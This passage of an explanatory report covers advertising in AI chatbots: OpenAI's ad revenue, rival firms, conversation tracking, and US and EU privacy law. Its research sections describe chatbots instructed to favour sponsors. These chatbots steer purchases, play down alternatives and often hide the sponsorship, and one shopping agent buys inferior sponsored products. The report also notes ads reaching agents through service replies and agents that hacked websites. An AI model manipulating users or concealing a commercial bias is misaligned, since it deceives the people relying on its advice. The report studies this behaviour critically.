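OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly from almost nothing. The company usually reports a run rate, which is recent revenue projected over a full year. The rate was $100 million by the start of April and $1 billion by the end of August. Chief financial officer Sarah Friar said it was $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

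The last figure may not hold through January. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its run rate, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, notes that companies sometimes base one on a single day. Cyber Monday is one of the busiest days of the year for online advertisers. A run rate of $3 billion a year for ChatGPT's advertising would be about $8 million a day.

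Actual advertising revenue for 2026 will be much lower. Interpolating between the reported rates gives an estimate of $500 million to $1 billion for the year. OpenAI has projected total revenue of about $35 billion, so advertising would supply at most 3% of it.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* compared this with 20,000 in late August, although OpenAI's newer figure counts every advertiser that has ever run a campaign. The Information also reported a total of 83 countries, which is probably a mistake, since it counted 63 in September and 26 more makes 89.

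MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that several agencies had complained on LinkedIn about poor results from the ads a few days before OpenAI announced its $1 billion rate. In the announcement, OpenAI cited an online shop that made three dollars in sales for each dollar it spent on advertisements. This is a single example that OpenAI selected, and a shop that keeps less than a third of its sales as gross profit would lose money at that return.

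Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, puts paying subscribers at about one in twelve of the 1.2 billion weekly users. The subscriber count includes business plans, so the share of ordinary consumers who pay must be smaller.

That leaves about 1.1 billion people who do not pay. At the $2 billion rate, advertising brings in around $1.80 a year for each of them, or roughly one paid click every two years at the bids OpenAI recommends. An American who subscribes to Go pays $96 a year, about as much as advertising brings in for 50 free users.

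Vizio, by comparison, earned about $37 a year in platform revenue from each active television. If ChatGPT earned as much from every free user, it would take in about $41 billion a year. The comparison overstates ChatGPT's prospects, because Vizio's figure covers whole households, mostly in a country where advertising is expensive, and includes income from subscriptions and data. Even so, it explains why OpenAI might accept a small advertising business for now.

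OpenAI needs the money. Forlini cites reports that it expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in this year, and that its revenue run rate has been stuck at around $50 billion for two months, about 20% below its internal target. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter.

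OpenAI does not publish what it costs to answer free users, and these losses don't measure it, because much of the spending goes on training new models and on computing capacity for paying customers. OpenAI has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to Forlini's source, so it could afford to run a free service with few advertisements for some time. But it plans to go public in 2027, and investors will want to see another source of growth. A company spokesperson has already told Fortune that advertising is "scaling rapidly".

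### Meta, Google, Microsoft and smaller rivals

Meta can profit from a chat without showing an advertisement in it. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December it would use typed and spoken conversations with Meta AI to choose posts and advertisements on its social networks. Someone who talks to the assistant about hiking might later see an advertisement for boots on Instagram. Users can adjust their advertising preferences, but the only way to opt out completely is to stop using the assistant. The policy did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea.

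Meta promised not to use conversations about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation for advertising. As written, this promise goes further than OpenAI's rule about where ads can appear, because it covers what Meta does with the conversation afterwards. OpenAI gives people much more control over how their other conversations are used.

Google started with its AI search features. In October 2024 it put advertisements in AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, and in 2025 it began testing them in AI Mode, a conversational version of search. When Adweek reported in December 2025 that Google had told advertisers to expect advertisements in the Gemini app the following year, a Google executive denied it. A month later Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the company had no plans for them and that he was surprised OpenAI had moved so early. Having "no plans"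 commits Google to very little, and Google can use Gemini to attract users while search brings in revenue.

Microsoft has more experience with advertising in assistants than either company. It began placing advertisements in Bing Chat, the forerunner of its Copilot assistant, in 2023. The consumer version of Copilot shows labeled advertisements beneath the answer, but people who sign in with a work account do not see them.

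Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear among the suggestions of Grok, xAI's assistant. He presented this as a way to pay for expensive chips. If paid suggestions appear among the assistant's own recommendations, users will find it harder to tell the two apart than they do in ChatGPT. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that summer that he saw a role for advertising in longer conversations with Alexa+, the newer version of Alexa. Amazon includes Alexa+ with Prime membership, so many people who might see those advertisements already pay the company.

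Perplexity, an AI search company, has moved away from advertising. In November 2024 it began selling sponsored follow-up questions, which appeared beside an answer and led to a reply written by Perplexity's system. In spring 2025 its chief executive talked of using data from a new web browser to sell highly personalised advertisements. By February 2026 the company was phasing advertising out, and its executives said they feared it would make people doubt the answers. Perplexity had earned little from advertising, so it had little revenue to lose, but its decision shows that a company can withdraw advertising after introducing it.

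On 4 February 2026, five days before ChatGPT's advertising trial began, Anthropic promised that Claude would have no sponsored links beside conversations, no answers influenced by advertisers and no product placements that users had not asked for. It then ran Super Bowl commercials mocking advertisements in AI. Altman called the commercials dishonest because they showed paid messages inside the answers.

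Anthropic left room to change its promise to keep advertisements out of Claude, saying it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider. The promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because businesses pay for much of Claude's use. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 2026, and they may come to regard free users without advertisements as an expense.

### Assistants inside televisions

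Some of these assistants now run on the televisions described earlier. Samsung added Copilot to its 2025 models in August 2025 and Perplexity in October. Google began putting Gemini on televisions that run Google TV in September 2025, starting with a TCL set.

In December 2025 owners of LG televisions discovered that a software update had put Copilot on their home screens and that they could not delete it. After complaints, LG replied that the icon was only a shortcut to Copilot in the television's web browser, and that the microphone worked only with the owner's consent. It agreed to let people remove the icon. LG's monitors drew a similar complaint the following summer.

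This kind of shortcut gives Copilot no obvious way to detect a film or a games console on another input. Samsung, by contrast, designed its Vision AI Companion to answer questions about what is on the screen. If a viewer asks who an actor is, the television has to supply the title, a picture or a fingerprint match. The title would reveal the least, but any of them would connect the question to a particular moment of viewing.

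An assistant can do some tasks without sampling the screen. In some films, Alexa+ on Amazon's Fire TV can find a scene from a viewer's description, using captions and other information that Amazon already holds. The method matters for privacy because captions come with the film, while a sample of the screen might include images from any device the household has plugged in.

Usually the TV platform holds the viewing log and the assistant's maker holds the conversation. Samsung would have to share data with Microsoft before either company could combine the two. Google and Amazon each run both a TV platform and an assistant, so neither would need to get data from another company. But if Google TV does not itself use ACR, as Google says, Gemini has less viewing data to draw on.

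### Devices from the assistants' makers

OpenAI may soon sell hardware. In May 2025 it agreed to buy io, a start-up founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion. In early 2026 it said in court papers that its first device would not ship before the end of February 2027. It has already released Dots, an always-on software agent, to paying users worldwide. Plus and Pro subscribers do not see advertisements, so OpenAI has no immediate advertising use for the information Dots gathers about them in ChatGPT.

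Meta already sells camera glasses with Ray-Ban, and its advertising policy covers spoken conversations with Meta AI as well as typed ones. Someone wearing the glasses can ask about a product in a shop and later see a related advertisement on Instagram. OpenAI has made no such decision about its own device. If the device's price is close to cost, like the Echo's, that might suggest advertising will follow.

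## What can advertising do inside a conversation that it cannot do on a television?

The maker of an AI assistant can aim advertisements at needs that people have described in their own words, while a television maker has to guess those needs from the programmes people watch. The assistant's maker could also let a sponsor influence the answer itself, whereas ACR can recognise a programme but not change it. In laboratory experiments, chatbots instructed to favour sponsors have strongly influenced what people chose. Audits of ChatGPT's advertisements have not found sponsors influencing its answers, though outsiders can check only part of the system.

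### An evening's viewing and a ten-message chat

Suppose Helen, who is 58 and lives alone, watches the local news, a gardening programme, a baking contest and two episodes of a crime drama. The maker of her television gets a log of all this, including the commercials. The company might guess that somebody in the house is over 50 and has a garden. A data aggregator could add estimates of her income and home value.

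The next morning Helen sends ten messages to an AI assistant. She says she is having a knee replacement in three weeks and asks how long people take to recover. She tells it that she is a nurse, can afford six weeks off work, and has $3,000 in savings. Her bedroom is upstairs, and she has had nobody at home to help since her divorce in March. She asks whether to hire a stairlift or buy a reclining chair to sleep in. She also wants help writing to her manager, who doesn't know about the surgery yet.

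Even a year of viewing records probably wouldn't reveal the date of the operation or the size of Helen's savings. The chat shows what she needs, how soon, what she can spend, and what worries her. Her worries would interest a lender as much as a furniture shop.

People can reveal a lot about themselves in a short conversation. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had a language model write profiles of people who used their experimental chatbot, guessing each person's demographics, interests and personality. Each profile drew on no more than 30 minutes of use. The median participant sent 20 messages, typically of 11 to 13 words, so a profile might rest on only about 240 of the participant's words.

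Viewing records have some advantages over conversations for an advertiser. ACR logs whatever is on without any effort from Helen, whereas she has to decide to tell the assistant about her knee. If she had been asking on her sister's behalf, the company might have advertised recliners to the wrong person. Somebody who uses an assistant only to fix spreadsheets probably reveals less to it than to a television.

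OpenAI's rule against advertisements near health conversations would presumably cover Helen's question about recovery, but it is less clear that it would cover her questions about her savings or the stairlift. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how a language model could reliably pick out sensitive topics among the billions of personal questions people send it.

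### Advertisements woven into the answer

A television platform can choose which commercial Helen sees and which series to promote on her home screen, but it can't make the detective in her crime drama recommend a recliner. Producers sell product placement, but every viewer sees the same product. An assistant writes each answer for one person, so its maker could have it include a sponsor's recliner in its advice about Helen's recovery.

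Tang and colleagues tested this kind of advertising on 179 people. Their chatbot was a laboratory prototype that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 and mentioned an advertised product whenever it was even remotely relevant. Participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and the rest saw answers with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner.

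Between 67% and 88% of people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary advice. One participant said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." People rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements. When they learned about the advertising, they called it manipulative and intrusive.

The label did not work well. About half the people shown it said they had not noticed it, and only three or four of the 58 clicked on it (the paper gives both figures). More people asked the chatbot to stop advertising than clicked the label, which suggests that an assistant should accept such requests in the conversation. The groups were small, and the prototype advertised nearly eight times per conversation on average, probably far more than a commercial service would.

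*LLMAdBench* (2026) examines where to put such advertisements by comparing four placements in each of 258 conversations, with and without labels. People judged which version read more smoothly, which kept the answer more useful and which advertisement they would be more likely to click. A company could use ratings like these to make advertising less annoying, but an advertisement that reads smoothly may also be harder to recognise as advertising.

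### How far can an assistant steer a purchase?

The best evidence comes from an experimental bookshop. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 real titles. Some used a search page, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers chose a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would pick one about 20% of the time.

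The last column shows how accurately people identified the promoted books. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
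| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no statistically significant difference when the chatbot described every book neutrally, but instructing it to persuade had a very large effect. The chat format alone is therefore not the main danger.

The models often played down the alternatives by adding caveats to unsponsored books or describing them briefly and flatly. Conversations with more of these tactics were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, but this is only an association because the models chose their own tactics. They rarely invented claims outright.

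People who had been persuaded were about as willing as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, so the chatbot seems to have made them want it. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups. But the stakes were low because the book was free and the sponsored books, which were chosen at random, should have been as good as the rest on average. We cannot tell from the experiment whether Helen would pay hundreds of dollars extra for a recliner.

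In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the job of a flight-booking assistant, with standing instructions that encouraged them to favour sponsoring airlines without requiring it. Each model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Among the newer models, the rate ranged from 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

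On average, the models also recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. In a second test, customers asked for a particular unsponsored flight. When the models brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had been among the least willing to recommend the sponsored flight, left it out in nearly every such case. The researchers found no false statements about the flights themselves.

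These were real models following laboratory instructions, and newer models have since replaced most of them. No company is known to give its assistant such instructions about ChatGPT-style advertisements. But the results suggest that a company could not protect customers just by adding a sentence to the instructions. Most models became fairer when the researchers told them to act only for the customer, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often, in many cases over 90% of the time.

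*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models and reports that customers could remove the models' preference for sponsors with a simple request of roughly two dozen words, except when the sponsored product was harmful. But people need a reason to make the request, and in the experimental bookshop, only 22% of those facing the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias.

### When the assistant does the shopping

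An assistant that buys things on its own may be influenced by advertisements that other companies have placed, and its user might never see them. *CAVEAT* (2026) reports tests in a simulated shop with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a low reasoning setting. The model bought the best product every time until the researchers switched on sponsored placement, which cut its success rate to 63.3%. Moving an inferior product into a sponsored slot raised its sales from none in 60 attempts to 48.

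*Ads for Agents* (2026) studies advertising that reaches assistants through MCP servers, which are outside services that a model can call to get information or take actions. The model reads these ads as part of the service's reply. An ad shown below a ChatGPT answer is much easier to keep out of the model's input.

### Do labels help?

Neither the link in Tang and colleagues' prototype nor the labels in the bookshop gave people much protection. Sponsored choices were 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels and warning, but that difference could be due to chance.

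*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of about 1,500 people, reports that a chatbot was less persuasive when people knew beforehand that it was meant to persuade them. Of those who received this disclosure, 79% remembered it at the end. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,800 people, found that warnings that a chatbot was prone to flattery changed people's opinion of it but not its effect on them. Both studies used experimental chatbots, and the second concerned personal disputes, not shopping.

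Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may read "Sponsored" as a fact about the product and not apply it to the chatbot's arguments. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because their participants also received an explicit warning that the chatbot would promote some books. A label is probably still worth having, but it seems unwise to rely on one when the advertisement is part of the advice.

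### The case for separate advertisements

OpenAI responds that it keeps advertisements out of the advice. The bookshop experiment supports this principle, since sponsored placement had little effect without persuasion.

Two audits of the real product support OpenAI's description. Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, a study that Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published in August 2026. They created 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations. The ads were clearly separate from the answers.

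Lower-income accounts were more likely to receive advertisements. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds by 0.98, so a $50,000 difference would cut them to a little over a third. The researchers could not explain the pattern, and it does not show that OpenAI deliberately targets poorer people.

The other audit, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, comes from SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software. SE Ranking ran 50,006 commercial queries, and 12,974 returned an advertisement, always below the answer. Search Engine Land reported that ChatGPT cited the advertiser as a source in only 3.63% of the answers above these ads and mentioned the brand in 4.44%. The citation rate for Google's AI Mode was 11.53%, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results on Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*.

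Search Engine Land concluded that buying an advertisement did not seem to make a brand much more likely to appear in the answer. The low figures rule out an arrangement in which every sponsor gets a mention, but not a small advantage, because we don't know how often ChatGPT would have mentioned the same brands if they hadn't advertised. Somebody could test this by asking ChatGPT the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements, before and after a brand starts advertising.

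SE Ranking also found advertisements beside 28.69% of its healthcare queries. These advertisements may not have broken OpenAI's rule, which covers personal health conversations. Search Engine Journal points out that the queries were commercial ones that SE Ranking had filed under healthcare.

About one advertisement in seven was unrelated to the topic of the query, so OpenAI's matching is still fairly rough even when somebody says plainly what they want. Helen's assistant, for example, might have the date of her operation and still show her an advertisement for a bank.

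The strongest argument against relying on the separation of advertisements from answers is that a company can favour sponsors earlier, when it trains the assistant. The assistant could then prefer a sponsor's product without seeing an advertisement. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that users cannot inspect ChatGPT's training to check whether it favours some products over others. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to favour sponsors.

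A platform could also choose its questions to suit a sponsor. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this possibility in a synthetic test where the part of the system that recommends products has no information about the sponsorship. If the sponsor's recliner has an unusually good lifting motor, the assistant might ask Helen how hard she finds it to stand up, but not how wide her doorway is. The recommendation would follow from her honest answers, but the chair would not fit through her door.

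Separation also does nothing about the data, so what Helen has said about her savings could still help to choose the advertisement.

### What assistants pass on to other companies

In *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), Yash Vekaria and colleagues audited nine AI assistants that people add to their web browsers by recording what the assistants sent over the internet. They found assistants sharing prompts, identifiers and the contents of web pages with outside trackers. Those contents could include what someone had typed into a form. Such an assistant can therefore expose pages that its user never meant to discuss with it.

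Vekaria also worked on *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), an audit of chatbot websites. The researchers typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded the traffic. Seventeen of the chatbots contacted at least one outside company. Three of them, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay what visitors see. None of the chatbots with a private mode exposed the conversation or the user's identity to an outside company in that mode.

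*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 chatbot sites in May 2026, including some for health, law and education. Twenty-one sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and nine sent users' exact words. One legal assistant sent the title and the user's email address to Meta and ByteDance in the same request.

Much of this leakage seems to be accidental. Website owners commonly install trackers that send the title of each page a visitor opens. On a shop's website, the title might be "Men's Running Shoes". A chatbot often writes a title that summarises the conversation, so the same tracker could send "Knee replacement recovery alone". Trackers often sent the title when the user reopened an old chat, which a test with a single question would miss.

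ChatGPT was among the 21. Its website sent conversation titles to Meta, and it sent users' email addresses, possibly in coded form, to Google. OpenAI removed the trackers before Bekos and colleagues finished their study, and xAI removed Grok's. OpenAI has promised not to give conversations to advertisers, but that promise concerns the businesses that buy space in ChatGPT and may not have covered trackers on its website.

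An assistant without advertisements can still use other companies' software on its website. Jazlan and colleagues found that Claude sent Intercom, which supplies its customer-support window, the user's name, email address, and a page title containing a word from the prompt.

Privacy policies are not always a reliable guide to which companies receive data from chatbots. Jazlan and colleagues compared the policies of the 20 chatbots they studied with the chatbots' network traffic. Eight policies described the kinds of company that might receive data but named none of the companies the researchers had observed receiving it. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn named some recipients but left out Microsoft Clarity. Claude and OpenRouter gave much fuller lists. Bekos and colleagues found that several companies said they did not sell or share data for targeted advertising, even though advertising trackers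 on their sites were collecting details of conversations.

### What network traffic cannot show

Traffic audits can understate how the largest advertising companies use people's data. Gemini and Meta AI contacted no outside companies in Jazlan and colleagues' test. But Meta uses conversations with its assistant to choose advertisements, and counting outside trackers doesn't detect this because the data doesn't have to leave the company.

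Companies can also route data from outside services through their own addresses. Microsoft's Copilot sent its Clarity data to a Microsoft Copilot address. ChatGPT sent data to an address on its own site, and that data contained fields used by the analytics services Datadog and Statsig. An observer cannot tell from this traffic what happens to the data next.

The opt-out tests on televisions were possible because a television can show a film without sending fingerprints anywhere. Helen's assistant has to send her messages to the company to get an answer. If she turns off personalised advertising, her messages will still go to the same servers, and only the company can see whether it has stopped using them to build a profile.

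Researchers can still look for effects, as Iqbal and colleagues did with the Echo. They could mention a knee operation to the assistant from one account, keep another account as a control, and compare the advertisements each receives over the following weeks. A difference would show that the company had used the conversation. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it had not, because the company might use the data later or for something other than choosing advertisements.

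Even a complete set of conversations would not show how much an assistant influences what people buy. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) gives the example of a user who replies that a recommended hotel is too expensive. The user might book it anyway, or might never have intended to travel. The paper also cites a July 2026 survey of 2,338 American adults, in which about 57.5% of those who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation, and almost exactly the same share said a chatbot had put them off a purchase.

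## Which laws limit the use of conversations for advertising?

In most of the United States, a company may use people's conversations with its assistant to choose advertisements as long as it is honest about it. Many states require consent if the conversations reveal health information. European law generally requires consent for advertising based on a personal profile. When Meta began using AI chats for advertising in December 2025, it left out the European Union, Britain and South Korea.

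Section 5 of the FTC Act is the law used against television makers that applies most readily to AI assistants, because it bans unfair and deceptive practices in almost any business. The Texas law behind the Samsung and LG settlements is similarly broad. The Video Privacy Protection Act is little help, because a company that answers shopping questions is not a video provider.

Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) counts 30 wiretap lawsuits over chatbots in 2025, up from two in 2021. OpenAI is a party to any conversation with ChatGPT, so it can hardly be said to intercept one. An outside tracker that picks up the user's words faces much more legal risk. These lawsuits may discourage companies from leaking conversations, but they are unlikely to stop a company from using its own records to sell advertising.

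California's 2015 law on connected televisions may protect someone who talks to an assistant built into the set, but its advertising ban covers recordings that the maker collects to improve voice recognition, and a company can target advertisements using a transcript instead.

### A vague label

If an assistant had a setting called "Smarter Suggestions" that also supplied conversations to the company's advertising system, the FTC could reuse much of its complaint about Vizio's "Smart Interactivity". In its notice for businesses, the FTC warned against hiding a choice behind "plain-vanilla descriptors". OpenAI's "Personalize ads" setting would easily meet this standard. Its "Marketing Privacy" setting, which controls the identifiers OpenAI sends to its marketing partners, has a vaguer name, although OpenAI explains it on a help page.

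The FTC would also have a stronger unfairness case than it had against Vizio. Maureen Ohlhausen, its acting chairman in 2017, doubted that household viewing was sensitive, but she accepted that health and financial records were. Helen, from the earlier example, told her assistant about both a knee operation and her savings.

### A quiet change of policy

In its February 2024 blog post *AI (and other) Companies*, the FTC discussed companies that loosen their privacy terms after people have signed up. It said a company may break the law if it starts sharing customers' data, or training AI on it, and announces this only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive*, 2024).

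Lawyers at Loeb & Loeb distinguish two possible violations in *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024). Applying a material policy change to old data without people's agreement is unfair. If the company had also promised to tell people about changes and didn't, that is deceptive.

The FTC applied this principle in 2004 in a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out customers' information without their consent. According to the FTC, the company then changed its policy and continued to rent out information it had collected under the old one, without contacting those customers.

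ChatGPT's personalised advertising can draw on chats that people wrote before it carried ads. In an April 2023 post about safety, OpenAI said it did not use data for advertising or for building profiles of people. A regulator could argue that someone who confided in ChatGPT that year was relying on this statement.

OpenAI could reply that it announced advertising publicly and lets users turn off personalisation or delete their advertising history. That is a good response to the charge of acting quietly, but a weaker one for the old chats, because the FTC's rule requires people to agree and an off switch only lets them object. The result might depend on what OpenAI showed existing users before it began using those chats.

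### A broken promise

This is the easiest of the three cases to bring. In 2023 the FTC accused BetterHelp, an online counselling service, of promising to keep people's health information private and then giving it to Facebook and other companies for advertising. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing.

The closest known parallel among the big assistants is the trackers, since removed, that sent the titles of ChatGPT conversations to Meta. The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead, so it wouldn't matter much if the sharing was accidental. But the agency would have to show that OpenAI's promise about advertisers covered the trackers.

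An awkward side effect of deception law is that it restricts companies more when they promise more. If Anthropic secretly put advertisements in Claude, it would face a much stronger deception claim than Meta faces for using conversations as it publicly said it would. A company that promises little and discloses its practices in plain language faces little risk of a deception charge, however much data it uses.

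### Is the FTC likely to act?

The FTC's blog posts are not law. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reports that the agency deleted more than 300 of them in March 2025, many of them critical of technology companies. The deletions suggest that the agency's priorities have shifted, but they do not change Section 5 or undo the Gateway case.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they run their chatbots. It asked how they make money from people's engagement and how they process what people type. But this was a study without a specific law enforcement purpose, and it was mainly about children. A similar FTC study of social media and video companies took almost four years to produce a report.

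A year later the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The agency gave no details, but the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) links the investigation to AI agents that had hacked outside websites. Nothing in the report suggests that the investigation covers advertising.

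### The gap in state privacy laws

Around 20 states have general privacy laws, and nearly all of them let people opt out of targeted advertising. This right may not cover ads that ChatGPT bases on a user's conversations, because most of these laws define targeted advertising as advertising based on what a person does over time on other companies' websites and apps. They exclude advertising based on what a person does on a company's own services or on the person's current query.

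OpenAI's use of ChatGPT conversations to choose ads in ChatGPT therefore probably falls outside the opt-out. The same is probably true of Meta's use of Meta AI conversations to choose ads on Instagram, since Meta owns both. If so, the laws in those states would largely leave OpenAI free to remove its personalisation switch. The opt-out is more useful where data moves between companies, for example when a mattress shop reports its visitors' purchases to OpenAI.

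The rules on sensitive data are stronger. Most of these states require consent before a company processes information that reveals a health condition, although California instead gives people a right to limit how it is used. Information about Helen's operation would probably be covered, but in most states her divorce and the size of her savings probably wouldn't be. Washington has a separate health-data law that requires consent for uses beyond the service a person asked for and lets individuals sue.

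### What the new chatbot laws cover

States have been passing chatbot laws quickly, but the laws are not mainly about advertising. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 states with such laws by June 2026. Their basic requirements are the same. Companies must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, respond to signs of self-harm and give minors extra protection. California's newest law adds time limits for minors and alerts to parents (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

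Utah has gone further, but only for mental health chatbots. Its 2025 law forbids suppliers from using what people type to select or tailor advertisements, unless the advertisements are for the chatbot itself. Suppliers also need consent before selling health information, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025). The law probably would not protect someone who discusses depression with a general assistant such as ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not offer it as a therapist.

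Other states have considered broader rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states for the year. Some would ban companies from selling chat logs or using people's messages for advertising, according to the group's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026). EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill from campaigners, would also stop companies from using chats to target people with advertisements.

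### Bills and letters in Congress

Three federal proposals deal with different parts of the problem:

| Proposal | What it would do | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI Advertising Disclosure Act | Require disclosure when payment influences an answer | Using chats to choose a separate, labelled advertisement |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Ban profiling of minors and most reuse of their messages | Adults' conversations |
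| June 2026 bill on health and location data | Ban the sale of such data when people enter it into AI systems | Probably a company's own use of the data for advertising |

Representative Seth Magaziner introduced the first in August 2026. Companies would have to show the disclosure before or beside the paid content, and could not instruct an assistant to deny a commercial relationship (Office of Representative Magaziner, *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose*, 2026). The bill also covers instructions and fine-tuning data that a third party supplies or funds under a commercial arrangement (Office of Representative Magaziner, *AI Advertising Disclosure Act*, 2026), so it would apply to some sponsorship that happens during training.

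However, the bill relies on labels, which did little to protect people in the bookshop experiment. It also addresses paid answers, which audits have not found in ChatGPT, but not the practice that OpenAI and Meta openly describe.

The Youth AI Privacy Act is stricter, because it would let companies use minors' messages only to answer them or to fix safety problems, according to the Office of Senator Markey. That would rule out training as well as advertising. The bill had passed committee by August, according to Gluck and Fryc, who compile the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker. The third proposal would ban the sale of health data from AI chatbots, as reported in *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026). This ban might make no difference to OpenAI, which sells advertising space and keeps the conversations.

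Senator Edward Markey raised these issues in January 2026 in letters to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI. Markey (2026) asked OpenAI whether someone who discussed a crisis with ChatGPT might later see advertisements based on that conversation. The question was a good one, although he was wrong to call ChatGPT's advertising a first for a major AI company, since Microsoft had started in 2023.

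Markey asked for replies by 12 February. Anthropic publicly answered his main question on 4 February by promising to keep Claude free of advertising. In its published rules, OpenAI still doesn't clearly answer his question about later advertisements. When Markey's office promoted the Youth AI Privacy Act, it mentioned the letters but no replies.

### Consent and purpose in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any personal data, including data a company collects through its own services. A company needs a legal basis for each use, and it cannot collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. Answering Helen's question about recliners and building an advertising profile of her are separate purposes.

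In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a dispute between Meta and Germany's Bundeskartellamt that Meta could not justify personalised advertising by its contract with users or, without their consent, by its own business interests. The court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the stricter rules for sensitive data apply to all of it. That could matter a great deal for assistants, because a conversation like Helen's moves from surgery to furniture and back within ten messages. On this reading, a company would need her explicit consent to use any of that conversation for advertising.

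Even with consent, the law limits how much personal data a company can use for advertising. In October 2024, in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the same court ruled that Meta could not use all the personal data it held to target advertising without limits on time or type. An assistant's maker would have trouble defending an advertising profile based on every chat since a user opened an account.

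The law on contextual advertising is less settled. The company still processes Helen's words to match an advertisement to her current question, but it doesn't need to keep a profile of her.

The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from targeting advertisements with profiles based on sensitive data, and from showing profile-based advertisements to users they know to be minors. Instagram is clearly a platform, so both bans would apply there even if the data came from Meta AI. ChatGPT is harder to classify because the act defines a platform as a service that distributes information from its users to the public, and most chats are private.

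The European Commission can also designate a search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU for extra supervision, and OpenAI has reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature. A designated search engine must undergo yearly audits and keep a public archive of advertisements, but the act's ban on targeting ads with sensitive data applies only to platforms.

### What does Meta's map show?

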